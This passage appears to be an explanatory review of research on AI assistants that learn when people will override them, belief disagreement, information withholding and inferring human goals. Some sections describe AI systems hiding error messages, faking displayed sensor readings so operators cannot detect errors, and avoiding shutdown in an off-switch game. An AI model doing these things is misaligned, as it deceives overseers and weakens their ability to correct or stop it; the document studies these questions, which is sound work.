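| 0.2 or less | driver overrides | driver overrides | doughnut shop |
| 0.21 to about 0.4 | driver overrides | driver allows it | vegan restaurant, two steps late |
| about 0.4 or more | driver allows it | unnecessary | vegan restaurant, by the shortest road |

The driver thinks the detour is slightly worse than the straight road because they believe they will resist the doughnut. When overriding the AI is very easy, they reject the detour to save even two steps. When overriding is somewhat harder, they accept the detour but would still override the AI for a doughnut right in front of them. When overriding is hard enough, they let the AI drive past the shop, so it has no reason to take the longer road.

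In the middle range, the AI first tried the straight road, and the driver overrode it. The AI then updated its estimate of the driver and took the detour on later trips, which greatly improved the result. With a patient driver ($\gamma$ of 0.5 or less), the two agreed from the start and there were no overrides.

Çelikok and colleagues scored these trips by undiscounted reward, which favours the vegan restaurant, though it is debatable whether the doughnut is a mistake. By that score, a driver who found it harder to override the AI did better. A company could use this to justify making the override button hard to find. That would not break the rule against removing options, which sets no limit on how hard overriding can be.

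### When the person or the AI is wrong about the world

In the second experiment, Food Shelter, the disagreement was about probabilities. An agent moves around a grid collecting food, which appears in random places and is worth 1 point. Its shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing at each step. After a collapse, the agent loses 0.1 points per step until it returns to rebuild the shelter. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square instead.

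At first the AI had the correct failure rates, but the simulated person overestimated them, believing that straight moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed. Each override carried a penalty of 0.05 for the person and 0.2 for the AI. Within about ten of the 100 steps, the AI had inferred the person's error and override penalty. It then proposed diagonal moves when the person would not override them. This pair consistently did better than the person alone and better than a pair whose AI proposed its own best moves without considering the person.

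Çelikok and colleagues then gave the person the correct numbers and the AI the wrong ones. An AI that ignored the person now did very badly because the person kept overriding it, but one that learned to predict the person soon did about as well as the person alone. Çelikok and colleagues describe this as the person teaching the AI through overrides.

But the AI learned only which moves the person would replace, not that diagonal moves are safe. It stopped proposing those moves because each override carried a penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, it would have had no reason to stop, since the person's move would have taken effect either way. The scores include this penalty but leave out the burden of overriding on the person. The AI that ignored the person therefore scored poorly partly because of the penalty, and the task may have gone better than its score suggests.

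The person could correct the AI so thoroughly because the penalty for overriding it was only 0.05. With a high penalty, they would have let many of its bad moves pass. A high penalty therefore helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. The AI in these experiments always acted as if its own model of the task were correct.

In a third version, both had the correct numbers. The AI that ignored the person still did a little worse than the person alone, because its planning method only approximated the best moves. The AI with a model of the person did about as well as the person alone, which suggests that overrides can also make up for errors in an AI's planning.

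### The earlier helper-AI model

Çelikok and colleagues took the Food Shelter task from *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), where Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues studied what they called the helper-AI problem. In this problem, the AI and the person want the same thing but disagree about how the world works, and the AI is right. The person can override the AI but incurs a penalty for doing so.

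One of Dimitrakakis and colleagues' examples is a motorway where the faster lanes are riskier. The person overestimates the chance of an accident and wants to drive in a slower lane than is best. If the AI picks the best lane, the person may take over and move to the slower one. In simulations, an AI that planned for the person's mistaken beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed the person shared its beliefs. When the penalty for overriding was small, ignoring the disagreement led to even worse results than following the person's mistaken plan from the start, because the pair ended up carrying out that plan anyway and incurred the override penalties as well.

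In Dimitrakakis and colleagues' model, the AI knows exactly what the person believes and what they lose by overriding it. Çelikok and colleagues' AI has to learn both, and it can also handle disagreements with other causes, such as the driver's impatience. The models also differ in what the person knows about the AI. Dimitrakakis and colleagues have the AI commit to a policy before the task begins, and the person sees all of it and chooses the best response. They justify this as the end result of the person getting used to the AI over a long time. Çelikok and colleagues' person sees only the AI's next action and wrongly assumes that the AI will agree with them afterwards. A driver who has used the same car for a month is probably somewhere between these two cases.

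### Later models

The experiments by Çelikok and colleagues and by Dimitrakakis and colleagues used programs in place of real people. Çelikok and colleagues' programs followed the same override rule that the AI used to predict them. Their results show that an AI can find out how impatient or fearful a person is if the person overrides according to this rule, but they are not evidence that real people follow it.

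Several later models make the simulated person more realistic. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) replaces the fixed rule with a probability that the person follows the advice, and lets the AI say nothing when the person is doing well. De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) had an AI advise simulated people on planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock without knowing their goals or biases. An AI that inferred the biases did better than one that ignored them. Advising also did much better than learning the person's goals first and then automating the decisions.

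In *More Than Irrational* (2025), Zhu, Katt and Kaski studied people who reason well from faulty memories, such as someone who misremembers where they left a phone and searches the wrong rooms. In a simulated maze, an AI needed fewer than 100 observed steps to estimate how fast a person's memory faded. It could then give a small reminder to someone with a fairly good memory and direct instructions to someone with a poor one.

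In the centaur model the person can judge any proposal without effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, drop this assumption. A programmer may reject a large rewrite of their code because checking it would take too long, even if the rewrite is good. In the model, the chance that the person accepts a proposal is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)$$

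where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for the person, $d$ is how far it is from what they have now, and $g(d)$ is how much harder that distance makes it to check. The number $\rho$ measures how much the person minds this difficulty, and $\kappa$ how decisively they respond. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero.

Suppose $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $g(d) = d^2$, and the gain equals the distance. The person then accepts a proposal at distance 1 with probability 62%, at distance 2 with 50%, and at distance 3 with only 18%. But the AI learns much more about $\rho$ from the person's response to the proposal at distance 3. Almost anyone might accept a tiny change, so the AI learns little from that acceptance about how hard the person finds it to check a large one. An AI that aims only to get its next proposal accepted will miss the information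 it could gain from larger proposals.

In one simulated task, an AI that planned for what it would learn from each answer reached the person's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the better of two AIs that considered only the next proposal. The planning AI had no advantage when proposals were easy to check.

The two models also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the centaur model the AI's action goes ahead, while in the 2026 model nothing changes until the person accepts. The person's reluctance to make an effort therefore favours the AI's choice in the first model and the status quo in the second. For example, a car that takes a detour unless the driver objects will take far more detours than one that waits for the driver to agree.

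### What real people do

Experiments with people provide some support for this idea. Çelikok and colleagues cite work by Elmalech and colleagues, who found that advice that is slightly worse in theory can lead to better decisions, because people may find the best advice too hard to follow.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, tested a rule very close to the override rule on ten people who supervised a robot arm. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and the person could take over at any time with a game controller. In their model, as in the centaur model, a person compares the value of their own action with the value of the robot's and subtracts the effort of stepping in. But the result is a probability of taking over, and the person has to guess what the robot is about to do because the arm does not signal each movement in advance.

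The participants were in control 30–40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would step in than a neural network trained on their earlier behaviour, or than always predicting that they would not. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model accounts only for the present moment, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

A later study suggests that this matters a great deal. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. They trained a separate program to estimate how good each situation and action was. By its estimates, the robot's actions just before people stepped in were about as good as its actions at other times. What distinguished those moments was that the robot had stopped making progress. People tended to step in when

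$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

meaning that the situation had improved by less than some small amount $\delta$ over the last $k$ steps.

The override rule could still hold despite this finding, because the rule is about the person's own values and these values came from the program. An action that the program rated highly may have looked bad to the person watching. The finding is harder to reconcile with machine optimism, since someone who expected the robot to do the right thing from the next step on would have no reason to care that it had been stuck for the last twenty steps. These people seem to have used the robot's recent record to predict what it would do next.

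The difference affects which AI looks best in a simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six ways a robot can learn from people's corrections. Simulated people who stepped in after a lack of progress produced the same ranking of the methods as real people. Simulated people who reacted to single bad actions produced a ranking that matched less well.

The corrections were often poor, and sometimes the person just preferred another way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to do it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore built a robot that treats a correction as a hint about what to try. In tests on a real arm supervised by one person, it succeeded 10–50% more often than the methods they compared it with and needed almost 30% less human effort. An AI will often be mistaken if it concludes from an override that its own action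 was wrong or that the person's was best.

### Helping by taking options away

The largest of these experiments with real people broke the centaur model's rule. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. At each step an AI scored the possible actions, and the player could choose only from those with scores close to the highest. A single number set how close the scores had to be, from a setting that allowed every action to one that allowed only the highest-scoring action. An algorithm searched for the setting that gave players the highest average game score.

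Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players on their own, and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Straitouri and colleagues note that this kind of system does not rely on people knowing when to trust the AI. A player cannot override a good suggestion by mistake if the bad alternatives have been removed.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) proposes the same approach for impatience. It studies how to get someone who overvalues immediate rewards to finish a series of tasks, either by removing distractions or by adding shortcuts. An AI that the person can overrule could suggest a shortcut, but it could not remove a distraction such as a doughnut shop.

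The players in the wildfire game all wanted a high score, so they lost little when the AI removed a low-scoring action. The retired man who wants to pay his own bills would lose the thing he cares about if an AI removed that option. The comparison with unaided players also doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing actions. Some players might have done as well if the AI had only marked the best actions and left the rest available.

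## What happens when the person and the AI hold different beliefs?

In the driving and food-gathering experiments, the person and the AI could both see everything on the map, so they never disagreed about what was there. In most real tasks, part of the situation is hidden, and two agents with the same goal may disagree about it. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. Because people judge the AI's proposals by their own beliefs, they can override a good action even when they share its goal.

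A person and an AI can see the same evidence and still hold different beliefs. Two doctors who read the same positive test will draw different conclusions if one thinks the test is reliable and the other thinks it is little better than a coin toss. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

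### The rock-sampling example

Çelikok and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rover that collects rocks, a test task from *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012). The rover gains points for picking up good rocks and loses points for bad ones. It knows where each rock is, but not whether it is good. It can check any rock from any distance with a sensor that becomes less reliable further away. In the version in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a reading from distance $d$ is correct with probability

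$$\frac{1+\eta}{2}, \qquad \eta = 2^{-d/d_0}$$

The reading is always correct on top of the rock, where $\eta$ is 1. As the distance grows, $\eta$ falls toward 0 and the reading becomes little better than a random guess. The constant $d_0$ is the distance at which $\eta$ is one half.

The AI knows that the sensor works well at long range, so it wants to check all the rocks from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones. The person thinks the sensor is very poor at long range and wants to drive to every rock and check it there.

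Suppose a bad rock lies 8 squares off the rover's route. The true $d_0$ is 8, as the AI believes, but the person believes it is 2. For a reading taken from the route, the AI expects 75% accuracy and the person expects 53%. Both start at 50% and would skip the rock once they were 90% sure it was bad. When the sensor has returned $n$ more "bad" readings than "good" ones, the odds that the rock is bad are

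$$\left(\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^n$$

to one, which comes to $3^n$ for the AI and about $1.13^n$ for the person. The AI is 90% sure at $n = 2$. The person is then only 56% sure, and reaches 90% at $n = 18$. Because a quarter of the readings are wrong, $n$ rises by only one half per reading on average, so the AI needs about 4 readings and the person about 36. Driving to the rock, checking it and driving back takes 17 steps. The person's way is slow, but it is quicker than changing their mind.

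The AI could drive part of the way and stop two squares from the rock. The person expects 75% accuracy there, so two or three readings will usually convince them, and the whole trip takes about 14 steps. That saves 3 steps, while the AI's own plan would have saved 13. If the person thought $d_0$ was only half a square, stopping short of the rock would save nothing.

### A limit on disagreement

Çelikok and colleagues prove a theorem about how such a disagreement changes from one step to the next. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

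$$D = \sum_s b_{\text{AI}}(s)\,\log\frac{b_{\text{AI}}(s)}{b_{\text{person}}(s)}$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that an agent gives to situation $s$. $D$ is zero when the two beliefs are the same. When the AI is 90% sure and the person 56% sure, $D$ is about 0.28. If $D'$ is the disagreement after one more action and observation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D'] \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,D \;+\; 3\,\omega\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;-\; \left(\frac{\omega D}{\sqrt{2}\,\log(1/\mu)}\right)^2$$

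The *minimal mixing rate* $\alpha$ measures how much changes in the world erase old differences in belief. If two people disagree about the top card of a deck, their disagreement no longer matters after someone shuffles the deck thoroughly, and $\alpha$ is 1.

The *value of observation* $\omega$, from *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007), measures how informative the readings are. It is 0 when readings carry no information and 1 when every reading identifies the situation. For a single rock, it equals $\eta$. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how wrong the person's model of the sensor is, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the probability that either the person or the AI gives to any situation.

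When the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads from a given situation to exactly one other, and $\alpha$ is 0 unless every situation leads to the same one. Çelikok and colleagues also prove that an action leaves $D$ unchanged if it never leads two different situations to the same one. Two people who disagree about which corridor they are in may stop disagreeing when both corridors open into the same hall, but driving a rover doesn't change the quality of a rock. In the rock task, only measurements can bring the two beliefs together, and every measurement takes time.

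Measurements can also push beliefs apart, because $\omega$ also multiplies the person's error about the sensor. In the example, the person and the AI both start at 50%, so $D$ is 0. One reading raises $D$ to 0.10, and after two readings $D$ averages 0.17. The AI learns more from each reading than the person does, and the person catches up only once the AI has little left to learn.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it cannot show that convincing someone is impossible. It also seldom guarantees success. $D$ can never exceed $\log(1/\mu)$, so when $\alpha$ is 0 the theorem guarantees a smaller disagreement only if $\sqrt{\varepsilon} < \omega/6$. In the example, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.32 and $\omega/6$ is 0.08, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for any reading, even though about 36 of them would convince the person.

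The theorem is also about beliefs rather than overrides, and a person may disagree strongly with the AI about a rock that neither of them would visit. It assumes that the AI's model of the sensor is correct. If the AI's model were the wrong one, bringing the person's belief closer to the AI's would make their decisions worse. Çelikok and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and all their simulations used tasks in which nothing was hidden.

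### Why a helpful AI might hide something

An AI can sometimes do better by giving the person less information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither the person nor the AI sees everything. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward while giving the person strictly more information.

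An AI that shares the person's goal often has good reason to reveal information, even about its own failures. In one example, an AI installs software on a machine where error messages are switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without error messages, the person's best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. With messages, they run it only when the installation worked, which scores 0.5 on average. The AI therefore switches the messages on. Emmons and colleagues point out that under RLHF, an AI can instead gain by hiding error messages.

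The AI has a reason to hide information when it knows something that it cannot say. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The AI can see which versions will work with the programmer's other software, but it can only remove items from the list. If only one of four versions works, a programmer who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the AI removes the other three.

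This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that a rational person never does worse by having more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by looking at the AI's whole policy, and they prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the AI's policy, seen as a whole, does not interfere. For example, a programmer who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. The AI also has no reason to remove items if it has no private information, or if it can freely send the person any message. But real messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them.

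An AI may also alter what a person sees in order to learn what they want. In another example, a researcher is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The AI makes one look like it is built around graphics chips, watches which one the researcher picks, and uses that choice when it later schedules their jobs. This helps only if the researcher picks whatever looks best. If the two can communicate freely, the AI doesn't need this trick, because the researcher can say what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues argue, however, that asking before every decision would be a burden.

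Human error provides a further reason. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so a low $\beta$ means erratic choices. A programmer must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better, so the programmer values that setting at the average, 4. With $\beta = 1$,

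$$\text{summary: } 4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1} + \frac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1} \approx 3.86$$

The summary is worth slightly more because the programmer makes most of their mistakes when the settings seem close in value. But for a much more erratic programmer, with $\beta = 0.1$, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary only 2.39. An AI that misjudges how error-prone someone is may therefore hide information that would have helped them.

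Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The person saw half of each product's value. The AI saw the other half for two of the products and could hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five. That amounts to choosing for the person and violates the spirit of the centaur model's rule against removing options. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what they knew.

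Evidence for withholding also comes from outside these small games. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) used data on about 1,500 homes to simulate a reader who takes each fact at face value. The reader made better judgements from ten features chosen for each home than from all 43. A true fact can mislead, for instance when a house has an unusually large kitchen but is ordinary in every other way.

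Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, tested a program that shows people extra information only when it predicts this will reduce their errors. In two user studies, people did at least as well when the program chose when to show the information as when they chose themselves. But they seemed to follow the information less when they had not asked for it, so good timing may not be enough to change someone's mind.

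### Explaining, giving way or acting on unshared beliefs

An AI that knows something the person does not believe can spend effort on explaining it, accept a worse decision, or act on its own belief anyway. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, give a formula for choosing between explaining and giving way. Their planner minimises

$$|E| + a \times (\text{extra cost of the plan})$$

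where $|E|$ is the number of facts it has to explain and $a$ sets how much a worse plan matters. In their main example, a robot searches a damaged building while its commander looks at an old map. The robot can take a new gap in a wall and explain three changes to the map, or clear some rubble, stay closer to the expected route and explain one.

Averaged across the maps in their user study, the best plans had a cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required explaining one fact, and plans that fitted the person's map had a cost of 16 and required no explanation. If these averages described a single task, the robot should explain fully when $a$ is above 0.5 and do what the person expects when $a$ is below about 0.13. Even when the plan was already the best one on their own map, the 27 participants asked for an explanation about a third of the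 time.

Explaining leaves the person better informed and able to object, and its benefits can last. If the rover has many rocks ahead, the AI could predict the quality of the first few from a distance and then drive over so that the person can check. Those trips save no time, but a person who sees the predictions come true may trust the sensor for the rest. An AI can also keep explanations rare. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) mentions a person's false belief only when it gets in the way of what they are doing. Chakraborti and colleagues' formula counts facts as if the person will accept each one, but the rover's operator can hear that the sensor is good and still not believe it.

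When the AI gives way, the operator has to take 13 extra steps for each bad rock. This is reasonable when extra steps do little harm or when the AI might be wrong, since a check on top of the rock shows both of them who is right. It is a poor choice when delay is dangerous, and if the AI never shows what the sensor can do, the operator will keep taking the extra steps at every bad rock.

The strongest evidence for having an AI act on beliefs the user doesn't share comes from *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020). The paper describes an assistant that alters what users see to offset their usual misreading, so that they form accurate beliefs. In a game about landing a spacecraft, it learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, possibly because players tend to underestimate tilt. Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks and did substantially better than with unaltered displays.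 The assistant is meant to correct users' beliefs without steering them toward a particular action, so they still decide what to do.

The user can lose any independent way to catch the AI's mistakes. The rover's AI could take its 4 readings and then display 18 "bad" ones, which would make the operator exactly as confident as the AI. If the AI had overestimated the sensor's reliability, the operator could not tell from the screen. Private information can also weaken an AI's reasons to accept being switched off. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goal sometimes avoids shutdown because it knows things the person does not. Letting the two communicate a little never makes the best achievable outcome worse, but it can make the AI defer less.

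Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could reveal when they interfere with what people see and let people turn the interference off. This would protect the rover's operator but also undo the effect, because once the operator knew that most of the "bad" readings were invented, they would go back to being 56% sure and drive to the rock.

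## Can an AI tell a person's goals from their limitations?

The rover's AI knew that its operator wanted the good rocks, but an AI that helps someone in daily life often has to work out what they want from what they do. What people do depends both on their goals and on how well they choose. The AI could find a person's weaknesses by looking at where they fall short of known goals, or find their goals by correcting for known weaknesses, but it usually knows neither.

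The driver who heads for the vegan restaurant but stops at the doughnut shop may have wanted the vegan meal and given in to temptation at the shop, in which case they need a route that avoids it. They may like doughnuts better, and need the quickest way to them. Or they may have settled for doughnuts because they wrongly believed the road beyond the shop was closed, and only need to hear that it is open. The wrong help can be worse than none, since a detour would make a driver who prefers doughnuts miss the meal they wanted.

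Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, asked people to explain a trip like this one. People who had seen the driver favour the vegetarian café on two earlier trips thought temptation was the most plausible explanation. Others saw no earlier trips and did not know whether the driver's knowledge of the town was accurate. They more often wrote that the driver liked that doughnut shop or did not know that a closer one was open.

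### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is much worse than it looks. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Impatience, forgetfulness and false beliefs are all part of the planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

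Suppose the driver does two things. At the crossroads they take the road to the restaurant, and at the shop door they stop. Each of these accounts fits both actions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| a vegan meal | plans sensibly but gives in to a treat close by | a detour around the shop |
| to do exactly what they do (1 point for each action they take) | picks the action with the most points | nothing, since they already do perfectly |
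| to do anything else (−1 point for each action they take) | picks the action with the fewest points | stopping whatever they try to do |
| nothing (every outcome is worth 0) | by habit | anything, since nothing matters |

More observation resolves some ambiguity. A driver who always goes to the same restaurant may like its food or its street, and if the restaurant moves, their next trip will show which. But all four accounts still fit even if the AI knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

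A natural reply is to prefer the simplest account, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If that program has 1,000 lines, the strange accounts in the table need only those lines and a few more, such as an instruction to give one point for whatever the program does.

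A realistic account probably needs many more lines, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Adding two minus signs to a realistic account turns it into one in which the person wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards. The two accounts are almost equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

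Without further assumptions, an AI also cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express basic operations briefly, because someone could otherwise invent a language in which the true account is a single character. The proof also does not show that realistic accounts are longer than the strange ones, which remains a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, so any particular account contains choices that the behaviour does not determine. The mirror-image problem does not depend on this conjecture.

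The theorem also covers only what people do, not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against a confident Bob and stays in the game. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an AI could read the code and see which calculation she made. With a human Alice, it would have to know what her brain activity represents.

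People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and an AI also needs some to infer a person's goals.

### Assuming a bias or learning it

One option is to tell the AI which weaknesses people have. Evans and colleagues gave their program a list that included false beliefs and impatience that makes people abandon their plans. Some of the imagined drivers foresaw their own impatience and others did not. The program then used Bayes' rule to weigh goals and weaknesses together.

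In one test, an imaginary driver ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took a long way round to a vegetarian café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the driver preferred the café, because someone who foresees temptation will avoid the doughnut shop. A version that did not model impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the driver preferred the café. Both figures are fairly close to an even split, and there was no real driver to check them against. The experiment shows that the program uses some of the assumptions people make about each other.

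An AI that assumes the wrong bias can do damage. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that assumes the student was impatient might instead infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

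If the AI knows a person's bias, though, mistakes can make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the AI can't tell from their route which one is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to imitate how those people planned. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the AI knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

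They then measured how much of the possible reward an AI would earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred. The average was 89.5% when the goals were known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and 86.4% when no goals were known but the network started out as a rational planner. Assuming that everyone was perfectly rational gave 67.0%, and allowing for random errors gave 79.7%.

A drawback of the learning method is that a neural network plans only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning program earned 98.1% and the network with known goals earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems need to combine learning from data with knowledge of particular human biases.

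### Asking, or settling for a useful model

Asking the driver seems simpler. But an answer is also something a person does, and it has causes other than their goals. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who compare two options, $i$ and $j$. If $q$ is the probability that they choose $i$, the model is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta$$

where $v$ is the value of each option to the person, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to the difference, and $\eta$ is a pull towards one option regardless of its value. If a driver chooses the doughnut in 73% of comparisons, the left side is about 1. With $\beta = 1$, the doughnut may be worth 1 more than the vegan meal with no pull at all. The vegan meal may equally be worth 1 more, with a pull of 2 towards the doughnut. Thousands of further answers would only measure the 73% more precisely.

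This result applies to an AI that collects answers passively. An AI that can change how or when it asks gets more evidence. For example, it could list the vegan meal first and see how much the answers change, or ask after the person has eaten.

People can also say things that a choice between two meals could not express. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An AI can learn a great deal from hearing this if it gives more weight to the regret than to the smoking. That weighting is a normative assumption, reasonable in this case but less safe as a general rule. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values.

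Çelikok and colleagues claim less for their centaur. They write that all models of humans are wrong but some are useful, and that their AI only has to find a model good enough to help. To plan the detour, for example, it needed to know which roads the driver would allow, but not exactly how impatient the driver was.

Economists have a similar result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some predictions about how people would behave in new circumstances hold even when the data fit many combinations of goals, beliefs and patience. It also notes that beliefs are easier to infer when the goal is known, for instance when we know that a serving player wants to win the game.

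But the driver's AI also knew the goal. Çelikok and colleagues had given it the value of each meal, so it never had to consider that the driver might prefer doughnuts. A model that predicts when the driver will override the AI can help the AI choose a detour the driver will accept. Whether that detour helps depends on the driver's goal, and an AI that is wrong about the goal can use the same model to get an unhelpful detour accepted.

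### How far a small error can spread

All of these methods rely on a model of the person that is at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any error in the model, however small, can lead the AI to infer a badly wrong goal. The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but deviates at precisely the actions the AI observed, which is unlikely in practice.

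Their good news is a limit on the average error. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true goal and $\tilde\theta$ the numbers that the AI infers. If $\pi^*$ is how the person really acts and $\tilde\pi$ how the model assumes they act, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

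$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the measure of disagreement from the rock-sampling theorem, applied here to actions, and $c$ measures how sharply the observed actions point to one goal over others. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The result requires that people respond smoothly to their goals. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this condition fails, but many natural biases satisfy it.

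Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model less like a near-perfect pilot and more like these players, the AI's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.

This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model of the person would identify the goal uniquely, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The right-hand side of the formula compares the model with the person at the true goal, so a developer who does not know that goal cannot use the formula to check whether their model is good enough.

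Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the goal to be any reward function, and their results are gloomier. They ask when an AI with a wrong model of how people behave will still infer a goal that recommends the same best actions as the true one. If the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational, any error in that model removes the guarantee. If it assumes that people make random errors, and make worse errors less often, the guarantee holds for a wide range of people, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. But under every standard model, the guarantee fails if the AI is wrong about how people discount the future or how they think actions affect the world.

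A small example shows how the discount can mislead. Suppose a doughnut now is worth 6 to a driver, and a vegan meal three steps later is worth 10. The driver's discount factor is 0.8 per step, so the meal counts for $10 \times 0.8^3 = 5.12$. A driver who makes random errors, with $\beta = 1$ in the model from the software-manual example, will choose the doughnut 71% of the time. The AI knows what the doughnut is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It looks for a value $v$ of the vegan meal that fits these choices:

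$$0.95^3\, v = 5.12, \qquad v \approx 5.97$$

The AI concludes that the driver likes doughnuts slightly better, so it would bring the doughnut if both meals were equally close. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one a person used.

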